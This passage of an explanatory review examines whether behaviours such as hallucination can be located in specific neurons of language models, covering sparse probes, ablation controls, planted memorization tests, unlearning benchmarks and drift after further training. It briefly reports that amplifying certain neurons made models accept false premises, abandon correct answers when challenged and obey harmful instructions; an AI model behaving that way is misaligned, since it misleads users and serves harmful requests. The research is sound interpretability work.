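The researchers' alternative was to train the whole model to give different pictures for the adjusted embeddings, after which only 2% of the memorised images could still be recovered. This shows that changing all the weights can remove an image, but not that the image was spread across all of them, since a change to every weight also changes whichever ones stored it.

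### Neurons that predict hallucination

A dispute about language models is mainly about stand-ins. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models for neurons associated with hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. They collected true and false answers to trivia questions and measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a sparse probe, rather than using z-scores, to predict whether an answer was false from as few neurons as possible, and kept the neurons with positive weights.

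In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe used only about nine MLP neurons and classified 70% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 56% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. The gap was similar or larger in the other models. It also persisted on biomedical questions and questions about invented things, except in Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where accuracy was 43% with the selected neurons and 51% with random ones.

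Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons control a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. Compliance didn't rise steadily in every model, perhaps because large factors push activations beyond their normal range.

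Showing that neurons predict and influence a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour is located in them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma, and added five checks. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always or never answered correctly. Detection worked well. For Gemma, a probe ranked a random false answer above a random true one 81% of the time on trivia and 97% of the time on biomedical questions.

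### Why a sparse probe returns stand-ins

A sparse probe tends to choose arbitrarily among neurons with similar activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To limit the number of neurons it uses, training penalises the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty). If neurons C and D have identical activations and the best prediction needs a combined weight of 2, then putting all the weight on C, all of it on D, or 1 on each gives the same prediction and the same penalty.

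| Weights on C and D | L1 penalty: sum of absolute weights | L2 penalty: sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so the data provide no basis for choosing C over D. In practice the activations differ slightly, and chance variation in the sample determines which neuron the probe keeps. The L2 penalty is lowest when the weight is divided equally between the neurons. If switching penalties greatly changes the list of neurons, correlation between them is a likely reason.

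An outlier screen avoids this particular fault because it scores each neuron separately. It would flag both C and D, making the list longer but less arbitrary. The problem returns if the researcher shortens the list, as NeMo does by dropping any neuron that doesn't need to be ablated to produce the effect.

### Five checks on a list of neurons

The first three checks by Cavus and colleagues concern how the probe chose its neurons. For each selected neuron, they looked for an unselected neuron whose activations had a correlation above 0.7 with its own. They also refitted the probe on five random resamples of the training data and measured the overlap between the resulting lists of selected neurons. Finally, they compared the original list with the neurons that had the largest weights under an L2 penalty. The table shows the results for Gemma on trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ)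 and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open).

| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a close unselected match | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | above about 30% |
| Average overlap between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | below 0.7 |
| Share also ranked highest with L2 | 10% | 25% | 0% | below 50% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close match outside the list. This is strong evidence that the probe could have chosen others, although it would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons also have such a match. Correlated neurons may have different effects, because each adds its own vector to the residual stream. Ablating the close matches instead of the selected neurons would test this directly. Cavus and colleagues suggest this experiment but leave it to future work.

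The overlap between resamples is harder to judge. An overlap of 0.47 means that two lists of ten share about six neurons. Two random lists of ten from Gemma's 348,160 MLP neurons would almost never share even one, so the probe is clearly responding to something real. But the resamples share many examples, which makes their lists more alike than lists from entirely new data would be. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the warning levels are rules of thumb.

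Another check compared the lists of neurons from different datasets. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, the trivia and search lists shared one, and the biomedical and search lists shared none. Yet each probe did better than chance on the other two datasets, and the trivia probe ranked biomedical answers correctly 87% of the time. Many different small sets of neurons therefore seem to carry information about whether an answer is false.

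Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared on Gemma's trivia and biomedical lists and on MedGemma's biomedical list. That makes it a good candidate for a separate ablation, which Cavus and colleagues did not run.

### How much of the effect is specific

The remaining check compared ablating the selected neurons with ablating random neurons from the same layers. Each figure is the share of 500 questions the model answered correctly, averaged over five runs.

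| Model and questions | Neurons unchanged | Selected neurons ablated | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Ablating Gemma's selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and ablating random neurons lowered it by 1.4. Only 1 point of the drop, or about five questions in 500, is therefore specific to the selected neurons. In MedGemma, ablating random neurons moved accuracy by 1.8 points in the opposite direction, twice as far as ablating the selected neurons did.

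Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant and beyond what random neurons produce. However, their significance test compares the ablated model with the unchanged one, so it shows only that the ablation altered the answers. Ablating random neurons might also give a significant result. To show that the selected neurons matter more, the test would have to compare ablating them with ablating random neurons, question by question. The published results give one average for random neurons and no measure of how much it varies.

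The direction of the change is also ambiguous. If these neurons simply caused false answers, ablating them should have raised accuracy. But the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a model that complied less and declined more questions could lose points but not gain any, which fits the account by Gao and colleagues. General damage would also lower accuracy, and doubling the activations lowered it in both models. Cavus and colleagues didn't measure the effect on other abilities, and they name this as the most important gap.

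These small effects show that the neurons on a list can be good at detecting a behaviour while their specific effect on the model is close to zero. They don't refute the original interventions, which measured compliance rather than accuracy and covered more models and a wider range of factors.

### Planting the answer in advance

All these checks are indirect because nobody knows where the behaviour is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that comparing two attribution methods shows only whether they agree, and both could be wrong. The alternative is to put information in known weights and see whether a method finds it.

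Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained models to memorize 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons and trained only the vectors that those neurons add to the residual stream, until the model could recite the sentence. They then tested whether five localization methods could identify those neurons.

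All five methods did much better than chance. Ranking neurons based on their activations was the weakest overall. The best method learned which neurons to switch off together. When the researchers had trained 0.1% of the neurons and allowed the method to name 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the trained neurons in three of four models. But it was naming five times as many neurons as the researchers had trained, so if it found 80% of them, only 16% of the neurons it named were correct.

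This experiment is a hard test for an outlier screen because the training changed what the chosen neurons add to the residual stream but didn't directly change what activates them. A neuron could therefore hold part of a sentence while its activation and z-score stayed normal.

Chang and colleagues also tested text that the models had memorised naturally. They ablated the 0.5% of neurons that each method ranked highest for one passage, then measured how many words the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in other memorised passages. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B.

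| How the neurons were chosen | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Learned jointly (best method) | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Activations | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Ablating neurons chosen by their activations damaged the target less than ablating those chosen by integrated gradients, and damaged everything else more. Every method damaged other passages far more than ablating random neurons did. In GPT2-XL, ablating the neurons selected for one postal address also disrupted other addresses. The researchers couldn't tell whether the method had failed to find the neurons specific to one address or whether the model uses the same neurons for all of them. If the neurons are shared, no method could locate one address separately.

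Boglioni and colleagues planted information on a larger scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The researchers then used several unlearning methods to try to make the models forget three of the groups, and checked which weights had changed.

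Each method's score is how often it changed a random weight from the right set more than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method scored 0.515, while a method given the right set scored 0.915. The latter's changes were also the hardest to reverse by further training on other people's details, except for phone numbers and driving licences, where the best ordinary method's changes were equally hard to reverse.

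We can learn little about neuron screens from the score of 0.515. Some unlearning methods don't try to locate anything, and a model can stop giving an answer through changes in many different places. The planted weights were also scattered at random within each neuron. With three groups to forget, about 15% of nearly every neuron's weights belonged to the right set, so even a perfect method for choosing whole neurons would have had no distinct neurons to find. A fair test of an outlier screen needs information planted in whole neurons, including the weights that determine when they are active.

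### After further training

A list of neurons describes a model at one moment, and developers often continue training the model after someone has studied it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026) tracked how such training changed the parts of two language models that mattered for particular tasks. They worked with whole weight matrices and measured how much the output changed when they altered the connection from one matrix to another. They then added up the changes in these effects to measure how far a task had moved within the model.

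The important connections shifted in every task examined, even on examples that the model had answered perfectly before training began. Connections involving attention usually shifted more than those involving MLPs, and connections shifted less in factual tasks than in tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern. The smaller shifts for MLPs don't show that the same neurons remained responsible for the behaviour, because an MLP matrix contains thousands of neurons and its overall effect could stay the same while the neurons producing it changed.

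Some of the apparent movement may also be measurement error. For arithmetic, Chen and colleagues ranked the attention connections by importance twice, once on each of two random fifths of the data, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.45. The distance between two such measurements of an unchanged model would be a useful baseline for judging the movement.

They also tested whether the old locations were useful in practice. They trained only the parts that had mattered for arithmetic before training, and compared this with training an equal number of random parts. Training the located parts had no clear advantage. Using parts located after an earlier round of training worked better, which suggests that the old locations were out of date. For removing biological knowledge, a more factual task, the located parts did slightly better than random ones: the model failed 73.6% of the questions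 it was supposed to forget with the located parts, and 71.6% with random parts.

There is less evidence about individual neurons. Gao and colleagues found that neurons selected in models trained to follow instructions could also be used to detect false answers in the same models before that training. Cavus and colleagues selected nine neurons in Gemma using trivia questions and seven in MedGemma using biomedical questions, and three neurons were on both lists. That overlap is far larger than chance would produce, but most of each list was different. Because both the model and the questions changed, the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the medical training.

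### Tests that a localisation claim should pass

A researcher who claims that a behaviour is located in particular neurons should be able to report the results of the following tests.

1. Keep the neurons ablated and try to bring the behaviour back with paraphrases, unrelated prompts and optimised inputs. Run the same optimisation for something the model never learned, to see how much the search can create by itself.
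2. Ablate the unflagged neurons that correlate most closely with the flagged ones, and others with equally large activations. The flagged neurons should have a clearly larger effect than these in a direct comparison, repeated over many sets.
3. Switch off the other neurons in the same layers and check whether the flagged neurons can sustain the behaviour, using average activations as well as zeros.
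4. Select the neurons again from new inputs and with a different scoring method. Compare the overlap between these lists with the overlap between lists for different behaviours.
5. Measure the damage to closely related behaviours, such as reciting other addresses, as well as to general ability.
6. Plant a similar behaviour in known neurons and run the whole procedure on that model. Report how many of the flagged neurons are correct as well as how many of the planted ones the procedure finds.
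7. After any further training, repeat the selection and ablate the old list in the new model.
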